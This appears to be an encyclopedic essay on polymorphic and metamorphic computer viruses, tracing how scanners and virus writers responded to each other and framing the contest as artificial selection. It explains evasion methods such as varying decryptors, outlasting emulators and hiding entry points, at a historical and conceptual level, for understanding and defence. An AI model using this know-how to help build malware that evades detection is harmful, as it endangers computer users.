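# Polymorphic malware and the antivirus arms race as artificial selection for persistence

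## What do selection and persistence mean for a computer virus?

Malware is software written to run on other people's computers against their wishes. Some of it copies itself, and since the late 1980s the writers of self-copying malware and antivirus developers have been responding to each other's techniques. Antivirus programs search for byte patterns found in known malware. Polymorphic malware encrypts its own code and varies the short routine that decrypts it, so the bytes differ from copy to copy and the search fails. Researchers have often described this contest in biological terms. In their 1997 article from IBM's research laboratory, *Fighting Computer Viruses*, Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues expected viruses and antivirus technology to coevolve like parasites and their hosts. Taken literally, the comparison implies that decades of scanning and deleting have bred malware that is hard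 to remove.

### Copying and removal

A virus is a program that copies itself by attaching to other programs, disk boot sectors or documents. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, described it as a program that modifies others to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", which allows a copy to differ from its parent. The first well-documented virus to spread among ordinary users, Brain, turned up on several dozen diskettes at the University of Delaware in October 1987.

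Most of the viruses known ten years later attached themselves to application files. When a user starts an infected application, the virus code runs first, installs itself in the computer's memory, and then returns control to the application, so the user notices nothing. From memory, the virus copies itself into other applications that the user opens, until a shared diskette or a network carries one of them to another machine. A boot-sector virus is stored in the part of a disk that the computer reads when it starts, and from there it can infect any diskette in the drive. Macro viruses are stored in the small scripts that word processors and spreadsheets allow inside documents. Concept, the first macro virus that Kephart and colleagues record outside the laboratory, infected its first Microsoft Word file in late 1995. By 1997 it was the most common virus in the world, because people share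 documents more freely than programs.

A worm also copies itself, but it spreads between computers over a network without attaching to a host file. The best-known early example is the Internet Worm, which Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988. It entered machines around the world through security holes in less than a day. Cohen distinguished viruses from worms in much the same way, holding that a program that merely spreads through a network does not infect anything.

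The payload of a virus or worm is whatever it does besides copying itself. In Cohen's model, a trigger, such as a date, causes the payload to do its damage. Some real payloads only print a message, while others destroy data, and a virus can spread without one. Mistakes in a virus can also cause harm. The Form virus produced a slight clicking noise about once a month, but it also overwrote one sector of the disk directory. This caused problems only on newer PCs, which arranged the disk differently.

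A scanner is an antivirus program that searches files, boot records and memory for signatures, which are byte patterns that occur in a known piece of malware and rarely elsewhere. In the 1990s a signature was typically 16 to 30 bytes long, taken from a virus of several thousand bytes. The IBM group chose its signatures by measuring how often short byte sequences occur in a large collection of legitimate programs, then picking from each new virus the sequence least likely to appear in that collection. Rarity matters because a scanner may delete a legitimate program that contains a signature.

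When a scanner finds a match, it can delete the infected file or follow a procedure specific to that virus to remove the viral code and restore the original program. Repair is usually possible because most viruses leave the host program nearly intact, since serious damage would reveal the infection. Other antivirus programs watch for viruslike behaviour, such as changes to crucial files. These can catch viruses that nobody has catalogued, but they also raise more false alarms.

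Removal by signature is therefore selective. Antivirus software removes copies that contain the chosen bytes and leaves everything else, including any virus that lacks them.

### What selection requires

The usual starting point for a definition is Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin asked for individuals that differ, for differences in their rates of survival and reproduction, and for a correlation between parents and offspring in that success. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011), in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, applied much the same scheme to malware. Put in their order, the conditions and what would meet them are these:

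- Replication: a virus writes itself into another file, or a worm starts a copy of itself on another machine.
- Inherited variation: copies differ in their bytes or their behaviour, and the copies made from them share the difference.
- Differences in reproductive success: some versions leave more copies than others, for instance because scanners, users or operating systems remove the rest sooner.

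Lewontin pointed out that the argument for natural selection doesn't depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance and would work just as well for cultural transmission, so code passed from one programmer to another may count. Selection also doesn't require variants to compete for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Likewise, two computer viruses can be under selection without competing for disk space if one is removed more often than the other.

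Lewontin describes an experiment that shows how strong such an effect can be, even in something far simpler than an organism. Sol Spiegelman's group used an enzyme to copy RNA molecules in a test tube, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with the copying. With the chemical present, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Over 41 minutes, the ordinary type would go through ten doublings and the mutant about twenty, which puts the mutant ahead by a factor of more than a thousand. Without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minute, so resistance gave no advantage. Similarly, lacking a particular signature helps a virus only on computers where a scanner is looking for those bytes.

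Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions, including one that bears on malware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Samir Okasha noticed that a population can stay the same even when a trait is associated with having many offspring and offspring generally resemble their parents. This happens when the parents with the most offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. Selection therefore changes a population only if the survivors pass on whatever helped them survive, which is a question of heritability.

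### Selection without a plan

Selection does not require anyone to intend its result. In the chapter *Selection by Man* of his 1868 work on domesticated animals and plants, Charles Darwin used the term methodical selection for a breeder's deliberate effort to change a breed towards a standard fixed in advance. Natural selection has no breeder, and the individuals best fitted to their conditions of life generally survive and reproduce. Between the two Darwin placed unconscious selection, in which people preserve the animals they value most and destroy those they value least, without thinking of altering the breed. His example in *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* is a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those. Over centuries this would improve the breed, although he never meant to change it. Darwin acknowledged that unconscious selection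 blends into methodical selection and that only extreme cases are clearly distinct.

Unlike the keeper of pointers, farmers who weed their fields have produced a result they did not want. The Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov argued in the early twentieth century that some weeds came to look like crops because people pulled out the ones they could recognise. McElroy's review, *Vavilovian Mimicry*, describes three parts to the process: a model (the crop), a mimic (the weed) and an operator, which is whatever tells the two apart and removes one of them. Vavilov's main example was rye, which began as a weed of wheat and barley. Its Turkish name translates as the plant that torments them, and Afghan farmers swept its ears from their fields with brooms. In Vavilov's account, rye first came to resemble the cereals around it and eventually became a crop itself. But McElroy concedes that the practices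 that would have driven the change are no longer known, so the theory needs a case that biologists can still examine.

Barnyard grass, a weed of rice paddies, is such a case. On dry farmland it sprawls and has red or purple stem bases, but in the paddies of the Yangtze basin it grows upright with green stem bases, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice. In *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for the history of this resemblance in the plants' DNA. According to *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, a first-person account from the project, the team prepared by growing more than 800 samples in an experimental paddy in 2017, each in three replicates, and repeated the trial with about 250 of them the next year.

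Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019) describes a genetic comparison of 328 plants. The rice-like plants had less genetic diversity than the others and had passed through a bottleneck, a period in which few ancestors left descendants. They had split from the sprawling form roughly 1,000 years ago, around the time the Yangtze region's population was growing fast and rice was becoming the staple grain. The team also found signs of selection in genome regions containing 87 genes that probably affect plant architecture. One of these, LAZY1, controls the angle at which side shoots leave the stem.

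DNA of this kind is good evidence that upright plants did better, but it cannot show that people weeded out the rest. That part of the argument rests on what historians know of rice farming and on a comparison with the United States. Common barnyard grass is a major weed there, yet the rice-like form has never become widespread in the main rice region, the southern Mississippi valley. Kenneth Olsen, one of the study's co-authors, speculates in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight* (2019) that this is because American growers rely on machines rather than hand weeding. This is what one would expect if the rice-like form spread because weeders pulled up the plants they could tell apart from rice.

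The operator can select without perceiving anything. Vetch growing among lentils normally has rounded seeds, but winnowing could not separate a flat-seeded form from the lentils after harvest, so people sowed it again with the next crop. When D. G. Rowlands crossed the two kinds of vetch in the 1950s, round and flat seeds appeared in the second generation in the three-to-one ratio that a single gene would produce. Winnowing had selected for a small inherited change. McElroy would also count herbicide resistance as mimicry, with the herbicide as operator, though he admits that this stretches the definition.

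A scanner fits the role of operator well, with legitimate programs as the crop it has to spare and the virus as the weed. The people who write and run scanners want no viruses at all, but they can still select for viruses that scanners miss, just as weeders select for weeds they overlook. A weeder who knows rice will pull up most plants that do not look like rice, so the surviving weeds come to resemble the crop. A signature scanner, by contrast, removes only what matches its list, so a virus can escape by differing from the listed signatures in any way. Signature scanning should therefore favour variety more than resemblance to legitimate programs, whereas antivirus programs that judge behaviour would favour viruses that act like ordinary software.

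### What persists, and what supplies the changes

A virus persists if it continues to exist despite attempts to remove it, but this is ambiguous until we specify what has survived. Lewontin's principles apply to populations and species as well as to single organisms, and malware can also persist at more than one level.

The smallest unit is a copy, which ends when somebody deletes or repairs the infected file. A strain is all the copies that share the same underlying program, and it can survive the loss of nearly all of them. Strains belong to a family when they descend from shared source code or from edits of one another. Families are common because, as Kephart and colleagues observed, programmers often build new viruses from key parts of old ones. This reuse lets a scanner recognise dozens of distinct viruses with a single 20-byte signature taken from their shared code. A technique, such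 as attaching to program files or encrypting the virus body, is harder for scanners to target. It can pass between families that share no code, because a programmer who has only heard of it can write a new version.

The technique of attaching a virus to a program outlasted most of the early viruses that used it. Around 1992 many PC users moved to Windows 3.1, which crashed easily when infected with a typical file virus of the period. People cleaned or reinstalled their machines to stop the crashes, often without knowing that a virus was the cause, and the file infectors then in circulation nearly died out. Iliopoulos and colleagues describe a later virus, Pinfi, that used the same technique to attach itself to worms and travel with them, and security products did not always recognise a worm once Pinfi had infected it.

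The changes that help a strain or a family last can also have different origins. Some changes to malware are deliberate, whereas farmers did not design upright barnyard grass, and Darwin's breeder did not try to cause variation but worked with the differences that animals already showed. A computer virus may carry a mutation engine, a part of its own code that writes a new, functionally equivalent decryption routine for each copy. It may change by accident, as when a copying fault corrupts a few bytes and the damaged copy still runs. Or an author may change it on purpose, by hand or with a tool, and release the new version. Iliopoulos and colleagues put the number of new malicious programs in 2007 at more than 700,000 and believed that human engineering accounted for all of the new viruses.

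Unlike a weed, a virus author can also find out what a scanner looks for and change exactly that. Deletion can therefore work in two ways. It can thin out the versions that scanners recognise, leaving other existing versions to spread, as weeding does, or it can prompt a programmer to write a new version. The two are hard to distinguish by their results, since in both cases a detected strain disappears and one that is harder to detect replaces it. Separating them requires identifying, for each advance in resistance to removal, who or what did the selecting and where the variation came from.

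## How did scanners and self-altering viruses answer each other?

A signature can catch every copy of a virus only if every copy contains it. Virus authors therefore made the copies differ, and antivirus developers looked for whatever stayed the same. At first this was the decryption routine, and later the decrypted code in memory.

### Fixed code

The first file viruses made identical copies of themselves, so signatures were enough to find them. According to Nachenberg (1997), in *Computer Virus—Coevolution*, the earliest scanners searched each entire file. This took too long on the PCs of the period once there were hundreds of signatures.

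Developers made scanning faster by relying on where viruses attach. Almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the host program, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file. Most also took control at the program's entry point, the first instruction to run, because this guarantees that the virus runs when the program does. An entry-point scanner starts at that instruction, follows any jumps to other parts of the program until it reaches an instruction that is not a jump, and searches for signatures only there.

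Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, explains entry-point scanning by comparing a program to a notepad that lists five steps for sending a fax. A virus changes line 1 to "Skip to step 6", puts its own instructions on lines 6 to 8 and keeps the original first step on line 9, so the fax can still go out. An entry-point scanner searches line 1 of a clean notepad, but on an infected one it follows the jump and searches line 6.

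### Encrypted bodies

Cascade was the first encrypted virus, according to a survey of encryption techniques that Fridrik Skulason wrote for the British journal Virus Bulletin (1990). An encrypted virus has two parts, a short decryptor and a scrambled body. When a user starts the infected program, the decryptor restores the body in memory and runs it. To infect another program, the virus encrypts a new copy of its body, usually with a different key, and attaches the copy and the decryptor to that program.

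In Nachenberg's example, line 6 of the notepad becomes the decryptor. It tells the reader to shift every letter from line 7 onward back by a certain number of places in the alphabet. Two copies of the same virus might then look like this:

| | Copy with a key of 1 | Copy with a key of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line 6 (decryptor) | Starting at line 7, shift each letter back by one | Starting at line 7, shift each letter back by two |
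| Line 7 as stored | WJSVT jotusvdujpot | XKTWU kpuvtwevkqpu |
| Line 7 once decrypted | VIRUS instructions | VIRUS instructions |

The two stored versions of line 7 differ in every letter, and a search for "VIRUS instructions" finds neither. But line 6 has to stay readable, because the computer must follow it before it can read anything else. Line 6 is the same in both copies except for the number at the end, so a scanner can search for its wording and ignore the number.

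Real viruses mostly used an operation called exclusive-or, which combines each byte with a key and restores the original byte when repeated, so one routine can both encrypt and decrypt. Cascade applied it twice to each byte, using two changing values, one of which depended on the host program's length, so its body varied from host to host. Its decryptor, however, was identical in every infected file and long enough to supply a signature. Nachenberg says most decryptors contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, and that many researchers could name a strain from its decryptor alone.

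Skulason pointed out that virus authors were wasting their time devising sophisticated encryption algorithms. A virus must decrypt itself before it can do anything, so an analyst can always recover its body.

Short signatures caused errors, however. A scanner might report a virus in a clean program, or misidentify the strain in an infected one and apply the wrong repair. Developers at Symantec therefore added a second check. When their scanner found a suspicious decryptor, it tried to undo each of several simple encryption methods. Many encrypted viruses used such methods, so the check often succeeded.

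This technique is called x-raying. Perriot and Ferrie, in *Principles and practise of x-raying*, classify it as a known-plaintext attack, meaning an attack on a cipher by someone who already has part of the original message. Antivirus developers have that part because they have decrypted an earlier sample of the virus. In the notepad example, x-raying starts with the word VIRUS and the stored letters WJSVT. W comes one place after V, so if this is the virus, the key must be 1. Shifting the other four letters back by one gives IRUS, which confirms the guess. The same steps give a key of 2 for XKTWU.

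This procedure does not require reading line 6, so X-raying can detect a virus whose decryptor varies or would take too long to find. It is harder when a virus has several layers of encryption, and it works only if at least some text in the virus's body stays the same.

### A limited stock of decryptors

Scanners could recognize encrypted viruses by their constant decryptor, so some virus writers supplied more than one. Researchers call a virus with a limited stock of decryptors oligomorphic, from the Greek for "few forms". An early example is Whale, from 1990. Peter Lammer of the antivirus company Sophos found that it had a one-in-two chance of changing form at each infection, and that when it did, it picked one of 30 forms at random, as he described in Virus Bulletin.

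Jim Bates, who analysed Whale for the same issue, concluded that no simple search pattern could find it. But Lammer judged it relatively easy to detect in program files by normal methods. Its thirty forms are few enough for a developer to examine each one.

Whale was also conspicuous. Bates estimated that at least half of its code served only to confuse anyone who took it apart. The extra code made the virus almost 10 kilobytes long and slowed an infected computer by up to 50 per cent. He thought a virus with so much protection would usually reveal itself long before it could deliver a payload.

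Memorial, a later virus for Windows 95, could build 96 different decryptors. In *Hunting for Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie (2001) considered it possible but impractical to detect Memorial by recognising all of them. Most products instead decrypted the virus body and searched that, but some of the products Ször and Ferrie tested still missed some copies. The two researchers explained that an analyst has to study such a virus's decryptor generator by hand, because someone who only infects test files and collects the results may never see the rarer forms.

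### Mutation engines

Several months before Whale, Mark Washburn of Minnesota had gone further with the virus 1260, which he made by reworking the published code of an older one. Its decryptor needs only eight instructions. When 1260 infects a program, it scatters a random number of useless instructions among the eight and reorders them where order makes no difference. Skulason, who analyzed the virus in the March 1990 issue of Virus Bulletin, found that the longest byte sequence common to all infected files was three bytes. The online history *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* gives the length as two bytes for 1260 and one for Washburn's later virus V2P6.

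All of these are too short for a signature. Any particular three-byte sequence would appear by chance about once in every 17 megabytes of random data. But every file infected with 1260 began with a jump to a point exactly 1,260 bytes before its end, and all eight instructions appeared, in some order, within the first 39 bytes of the viral code. A scanner could detect the virus by testing for these conditions instead of searching for a fixed string.

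In polymorphic viruses like 1260, a mutation engine varies the decryptor while the body underneath stays the same. At each infection, the engine produces a new decryptor and a matching encryption routine. The virus encrypts a copy of its body, including the engine, with that routine and attaches the result and the new decryptor to the new host.

Two decryptors can do the same thing without sharing any instructions. On the notepad, "Shift each letter back by one" has the same effect as "move all characters 25 places forward, starting again at A after Z". An engine chooses among such equivalents for every step and adds instructions that have no effect. According to Nachenberg, the more complex engines can generate billions of billions of billions of decryptors.

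Most engines were far more complex than the viruses that used them, and an elaborate one often took weeks or months to write. A Bulgarian virus writer known as the Dark Avenger spared other authors this work in early 1992, when he uploaded his Mutation Engine, or MtE, to several computer bulletin boards. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, from the same online history, the package contained the compiled engine, the source code of a simple virus and instructions for joining an engine to a virus. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported that he also listed a telephone number for technical support. In an interview with a British publication, he called his engine far from perfect but good enough to show the idea.

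Every virus that used MtE had decryptors of the same general type, which also gave antivirus developers something to look for. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, found that he could detect these viruses by looking for signs of the engine rather than of a particular virus. Alan Solomon, a British researcher who had also worked out how the engine operated, told The Christian Science Monitor (*New Computer Viruses*, 1992) that MtE was not a threat, though he called the existence of polymorphic viruses "a major pain".

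### A detector for each engine

Developers wrote a separate detection program for each complex polymorphic virus. The program examined the instructions at a file's entry point and reported an infection if they resembled the output of a particular engine. According to *1992 Michelangelo*, the first MtE detectors from the better research laboratories found 90 to 99 per cent of copies, and the second versions found all of them.

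When the researcher Vesselin Bontchev tested scanners against MtE, most missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent. Ször and Ferrie explained how such a gap can grow if users restore infected files from backups. The user replaces the infected files that the scanner finds with clean copies, which the virus can infect again with new decryptors. Files whose decryptors the scanner misses stay infected. If the scanner misses one decryptor in ten and every restored file is reinfected before the next scan, 10 per cent of the files carry an undetected infection after one scan, 19 per cent after two, and about 90 per cent after 22. Eventually every file on the machine could be infected without the scanner reporting anything.

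Laboratories could not rule out such gaps by testing alone, because a large engine can produce too many decryptors to generate and check. A developer had to understand how the engine worked, which required a trained analyst and a lot of programming. Nachenberg writes that many companies could not spare the engineers for what was still a small minority of viruses. The finished detectors often slowed the scanner. They were also prone to false alarms, because a complex engine's output can be hard to distinguish from part of a legitimate program.

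Ször and Ferrie observed that many mutation engines were less random than they appeared, and sometimes a single search string with a few wildcards was enough to detect every copy of a virus.

### Generic decryption

In the mid-1990s, several companies adopted a method that did not require them to recognise decryptors at all. A polymorphic virus has to restore its body before it can spread, and the restored body is the same in every copy. Generic decryption uses this fact by running a suspect program in a simulated computer until it decrypts itself, and then scanning the result. Nachenberg describes a system with three parts: an emulator, which simulates the processor and memory; a signature scanner; and a control module, which decides how long to continue. They work together as follows:

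1. The antivirus program loads the suspect file into the emulator, where its instructions act only on simulated memory and cannot harm the real computer.
2. The emulator runs the program from its entry point. If the file is infected, this usually starts the decryptor, which begins restoring the virus body in simulated memory.
3. At regular intervals, the signature scanner searches the parts of simulated memory that the program has changed.
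4. If the scanner finds a signature, it reports the strain. If not, the control module either lets the program run on or gives up and treats the file as clean.

In the notepad analogy, the antivirus program no longer has to recognise line 6. It follows line 6, however it is worded, and then reads line 7.

Analysts could now take an ordinary signature from the decrypted body, so an engine that took months to write might need only minutes or hours of analysis. Identification also became more reliable, because the scanner could examine the whole body rather than a few bytes of decryptor.

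Clean programs account for most of the scanning time. The control module can run an infected file until the virus appears, but most files are clean, so it needs another rule for when to stop. Nachenberg estimates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but scanning a disk with 1,000 programs would then take about three and a half days. A module that stopped after 15 instructions unless it detected something that looked like decryption would be fast, but it would miss any virus whose decryptor began with enough useless instructions.

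The control module has to predict whether a program that has not yet decrypted anything ever will. Nachenberg compares this task to Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop or run for ever. As of 1997, antivirus developers had not agreed on the best way to make the prediction, and each product had its own rules.

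### Outlasting or confusing the emulator

Some virus writers exploited the time limit. Bistro, a Windows virus from October 2000, could put a block of useless code that might loop millions of times before its active instructions. The virus Crypto did not store its decryption key in usable form, so it tried possible keys until one worked. A user may barely notice such a delay in one program, but it can be a serious problem for a scanner, which has to emulate thousands of files and runs them more slowly than a real processor would.

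Other techniques relied on differences between the emulator and a real computer. Nachenberg imagines a decryptor that works only on the 80286, an older processor. An emulator that imitates the newer 80486 might fail to decrypt the virus. A scanner could in principle emulate every type of processor in turn, but by his count this would mean running each program 20 times. The restriction would also prevent the virus from spreading on a real 80486.

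Viruses could also make their activity depend on the date or their environment. Ször and Ferrie mention ACG, which often copied itself only on certain days, and Magistr, which infected nothing without an active internet connection. They imagine a laboratory testing its scanner on a Sunday against thousands of samples that copy themselves only from Monday to Friday. They also ask how an emulator should respond when a virus tries to contact a website that may not exist. A scanner cannot answer every such query correctly, and they conclude that some viruses would escape any emulator, however good.

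Virus writers also evaded scanners with entry-point-obscuring viruses, which take control somewhere in the middle of the host program. An emulator that starts at the beginning may stop before it reaches any viral code. X-raying does not require finding the decryptor, and Perriot and Ferrie describe its usefulness against these viruses as a second advantage.

None of these techniques made the decrypted body vary. An analyst who knew about a particular trick could still write a detector for that virus, as analysts had done before generic decryption. This was manageable for a few viruses, but Nachenberg warned that it would not be if many virus writers adopted such methods.

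### Metamorphic viruses

Generic decryption works only if enough of the virus's unchanging body appears in memory at some point. A fully metamorphic virus has no constant body to decrypt, because it rewrites its whole program, including the engine, into different but equivalent code each time it copies itself. In terms of the notepad, the virus now writes the instruction on line 7 in new words each time instead of scrambling its letters.

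Virus Bulletin (2006) described techniques that viruses used to alter themselves, from simple swaps of registers to heavy mutation of the code. Registers are the small storage locations where a processor keeps the values it is working on. Regswap, from December 1998, used different registers in each generation but otherwise kept the same instructions, so a search string with wildcards could still match it. Ghost, discovered in May 2000, shuffled its ten subroutines, which can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, but each subroutine stayed the same, so a scanner could search for the individual subroutines.

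Later viruses combined several methods. Zperm, which appeared in June 2000, inserted jumps at random places, so its instructions ran in the same order but lay in different positions. It also replaced some instructions with equivalents made of different bytes. For example, a processor can set a register to zero by subtracting the register from itself or by combining it with itself using exclusive-or. Ször and Ferrie concluded that no search string could find Zperm, either in files or in memory.

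A Russian virus writer called Zombie released Zmist in early 2001, and it was considered one of the most complex viruses ever written. Zmist splits a host program into individual instructions, moves some of them aside and places its own code in the gaps. It then corrects every reference to a moved address and rebuilds the file. The viral code becomes part of the host's normal sequence of instructions, with no jump at the entry point to mark where it begins. Zmist sometimes also scatters a polymorphic decryptor through the host in small pieces.

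This camouflage made the virus large and restricted which machines and programs it could infect. Its body was about 20 kilobytes long, whereas almost all the viruses Nachenberg described were under 4. It needed 32 megabytes of memory as a workspace and did not try to infect files on machines with less than 16 megabytes installed. It could infect only programs smaller than 448 kilobytes whose internal structure met several conditions, and it skipped a file if it could not determine whether some part was code or data.

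Because Zmist inserted itself at a random point in the host program, the program sometimes never reached the viral code, and that copy could not spread. An error while writing the infected file could destroy the original program and leave nothing in its place. Infected programs were surprisingly stable, though, and Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their tests.

Antivirus developers could still detect Zmist. When it used encryption, it enlarged one section of the host program in memory by at least 32 kilobytes without enlarging it on disk. A scanner could check for this mismatch, but some legitimate compressed programs have it too. A more precise method was to split the code into instructions, skip the useless ones and record the order of the significant ones. Ször and Ferrie said that this approach, combined with an emulator, made viruses like Zmist comparatively easy to detect.

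*Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, a Virus Bulletin conference paper, proposed a related approach, in which an antivirus program simplifies a suspect file's code as a compiler would. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, routinely remove instructions that have no effect and replace roundabout calculations with direct ones. Doing the same to a suspect file removes much of what a virus's engine added. The paper recommended this against Zmist and against Simile, a metamorphic virus known by 2002, whose engine rebuilt the virus's body by adding, removing, reordering and replacing instructions. In such viruses, the calculation that remains after simplification stays constant.

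Detection had become slow, however. According to Ször and Ferrie, detecting a single virus that existed only in researchers' collections could slow a scanner by 5 to 15 per cent. Most products still sometimes missed ACG, although the magazine Virus Bulletin regularly used it in tests.

Yet these viruses were not common. ACG and the other metamorphic viruses written for DOS, the operating system before Windows, never became a significant problem for users. Neither did Apparition, a Windows virus that carried its own source code and recompiled itself wherever it found a compiler. A metamorphic component written for the Hybris worm had not appeared outside tests by 2001. Bugs often kept even polymorphic viruses from spreading. Ször and Ferrie expected the danger to grow once virus writers applied metamorphism to worms, but up to that time the techniques that were hardest to detect had not produced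 the most prevalent strains.

### Judging programs by what they do

A virus that rewrites its own code must still copy itself, so antivirus software may be able to detect it by its behaviour even when no bytes stay constant. Antivirus developers used this idea well before metamorphic viruses appeared, both in heuristics (rules of thumb for recognising suspicious programs) and in monitors that watch programs as they run.

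Early heuristic programs read a file's code without running it and looked for suspicious instructions, such as one that bypasses the file system to write directly to the disk. Skulason considered their error rates unacceptable. Disk utilities use the same instructions legitimately, and an encrypted virus hides them. Emulation solved part of the problem by letting the virus decrypt itself and then recording what it tried to do. Some products let a virus infect imaginary files on a simulated disk. Ször and Ferrie found this very effective for DOS, but Windows was much harder to simulate, and a complete simulation would have made scanners too slow.

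Monitors work on the real computer. They intercept a program's requests to the operating system and raise an alarm at suspicious ones, such as a request to stay in memory after the program has finished. Skulason reported in March 1990 that very few viruses still made this request openly. Some altered the system's memory records directly, and a few found the original addresses of the operating system's routines and called them directly, bypassing the monitor. He also knew of one virus that froze the computer whenever it found the antivirus author Bontchev's copyright notice in a program, so that Bontchev's software appeared to have caused the crash.

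Another option was to check the host program for changes instead of searching for the virus. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and if it changes, so has the file. This works against any disguise, because a virus has to alter a program to infect it. But a checksum program needs a clean copy to start from, so it cannot detect a virus already present in newly acquired software. Viruses such as Number of the Beast also defeated checksums while active in memory, by intercepting attempts to read an infected file and returning the original contents. Users could avoid this by starting the computer from a clean disk before checking it.

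Ször and Ferrie wrote in 2001 that neither checksums nor behaviour monitoring had become as popular as scanners. One reason is that legitimate programs also behave like viruses. Cohen gave the example of a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition.

### What no detector can do

Cohen also proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is a virus. His proof supposes that a perfect detector, D, exists. Someone could then write a program that contains D and uses it to check itself. If D reports a virus, the program does nothing, and D has flagged a harmless program. If D reports no virus, the program infects other files, and D has missed a virus. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist. By a similar argument, Cohen showed that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent.

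This result rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is never wrong, but a scanner can still find Cascade or 1260. Cohen stressed that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and that for any scheme there is a virus that escapes it. A developer can also choose which kind of error to accept. A scanner that blocked every program containing a copy of D would stop Cohen's contradictory program, but it would also block some harmless ones.

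Real scanners have an easier task than the one Cohen considered, since they mostly look for known viruses of limited length on a known type of computer. But Spinellis (2003), in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses is NP-Complete*, showed that even this task can be NP-complete if a virus changes from copy to copy. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no one knows a method for finding them that is fast in every case. A fast method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. One example is satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true.

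Spinellis linked the two problems with an imaginary virus that carries a formula, a counter and a flag. The counter starts at 0 and the flag at false. Each time the virus copies itself, it reads the binary digits of the counter as true and false values and tests the formula with them. If the formula comes out true, the new copy's flag is true from then on. The counter then goes up by one. With the formula "(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀", this gives:

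| Counter | x₀ | x₁ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | false |
| 1 | true | false | false | false |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | true | true | false | true |

After four generations, the virus has tried every combination and its counter is at 4. Its flag is true because the third combination satisfied the formula. If none had, the flag would still be false.

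Suppose a scanner receives a file with the counter at 4 and the flag set to true, and must determine whether the file descends from the original virus. It does only if the formula can be satisfied. This is easy to check with two variables, but 50 variables have about a quadrillion combinations. A detector that was always correct and fast would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

Spinellis also explained that a practical scanner can avoid this difficulty by reporting every file that contains the virus's copying routine, whatever the values of its flag and counter. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the file's length. The scanner would wrongly report a file whose flag is true but whose formula cannot be satisfied, but hardly any legitimate program would look like that, and users tolerate a few false alarms. Spinellis left open whether metamorphic viruses could eventually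 vary so much that any pattern loose enough to match all their copies would also match many legitimate files.

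## Did antivirus software decide which malware survived?

Writing a detector for a virus does not by itself remove any copies from people's computers. If scanners were the main influence on which strains survived, hard-to-detect strains should have become more common than easy-to-detect ones. Testing this requires data on prevalence, which is how common a strain is on real computers rather than in researchers' collections.

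### Ten strains out of thousands

The most useful early data come from IBM. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) draws on six years of reports from several hundred thousand PCs in large organisations, mainly in the United States. Users ran antivirus software and reported infections to a central office, which recorded the date, the place, the virus and the number of PCs and diskettes involved.

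The IBM group counted incidents separately from infected machines. An incident starts when a virus enters an organisation from outside, and it counts once, however many machines the virus reaches before someone removes it. As long as organisations remain equally easy to enter, the number of incidents a virus causes depends on how common it is in the outside world, while its spread inside an organisation depends on that organisation's defences.

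By 1995, IBM had signatures for thousands of DOS viruses, and three or four new ones were appearing each day. Fewer than 10 per cent of these viruses had ever caused an incident in the sample. In the year to mid-1995, ten strains caused more than two thirds of all incidents. A hundred others caused the rest, most of them causing one incident each. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (Kephart and White, 1992) reported a similar pattern for 1991, when the top ten viruses caused 69 per cent of incidents and two of them, Stoned and Jerusalem, together caused 34 per cent.

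The ten leading strains of 1994–95 were Form, AntiEXE, Stealth Boot.B, AntiCMOS, Parity Boot.B, Monkey.B, B1, V-Sign, Monkey.A and 2KB. All ten were boot-sector viruses, although only about 10 per cent of known DOS viruses were. White and colleagues do not say how many of the ten, if any, were polymorphic. But variation cannot have hidden them well, because even older antivirus programs detected all the common viruses.

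Polymorphic viruses could also spread. Tequila was one of the more successful new viruses of 1991, and Kephart and White found it much more common outside North America than within it. The leading family outside North America that year was Cascade, which scanners could recognise by its constant decryptor. Neither Tequila nor Cascade was in the top ten by 1994–95.

Staff identified the viruses in these counts with antivirus software, so a strain that no scanner recognised could spread without being recorded. Analysts would probably have obtained a sample of any such strain once it became widespread, but the counts may understate how common new strains were in their first months.

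### A model of spread

The IBM researchers borrowed a model from epidemiology to explain why a few viruses spread and most did not. In the model, each machine is either infected or clean. An infected machine passes the virus on at the birth rate, b, and users discover and clean infected machines at the death rate, d. A cleaned machine can catch the virus again.

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues, in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), write out the equation for this model. If I is the fraction of machines infected, it becomes:

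dI/dt = bI(1 − I) − dI

The left side is the rate at which the infected fraction changes. The first term on the right represents new infections. It includes the factor 1 − I because only contact with a clean machine can cause a new infection. The second term represents machines that users clean.

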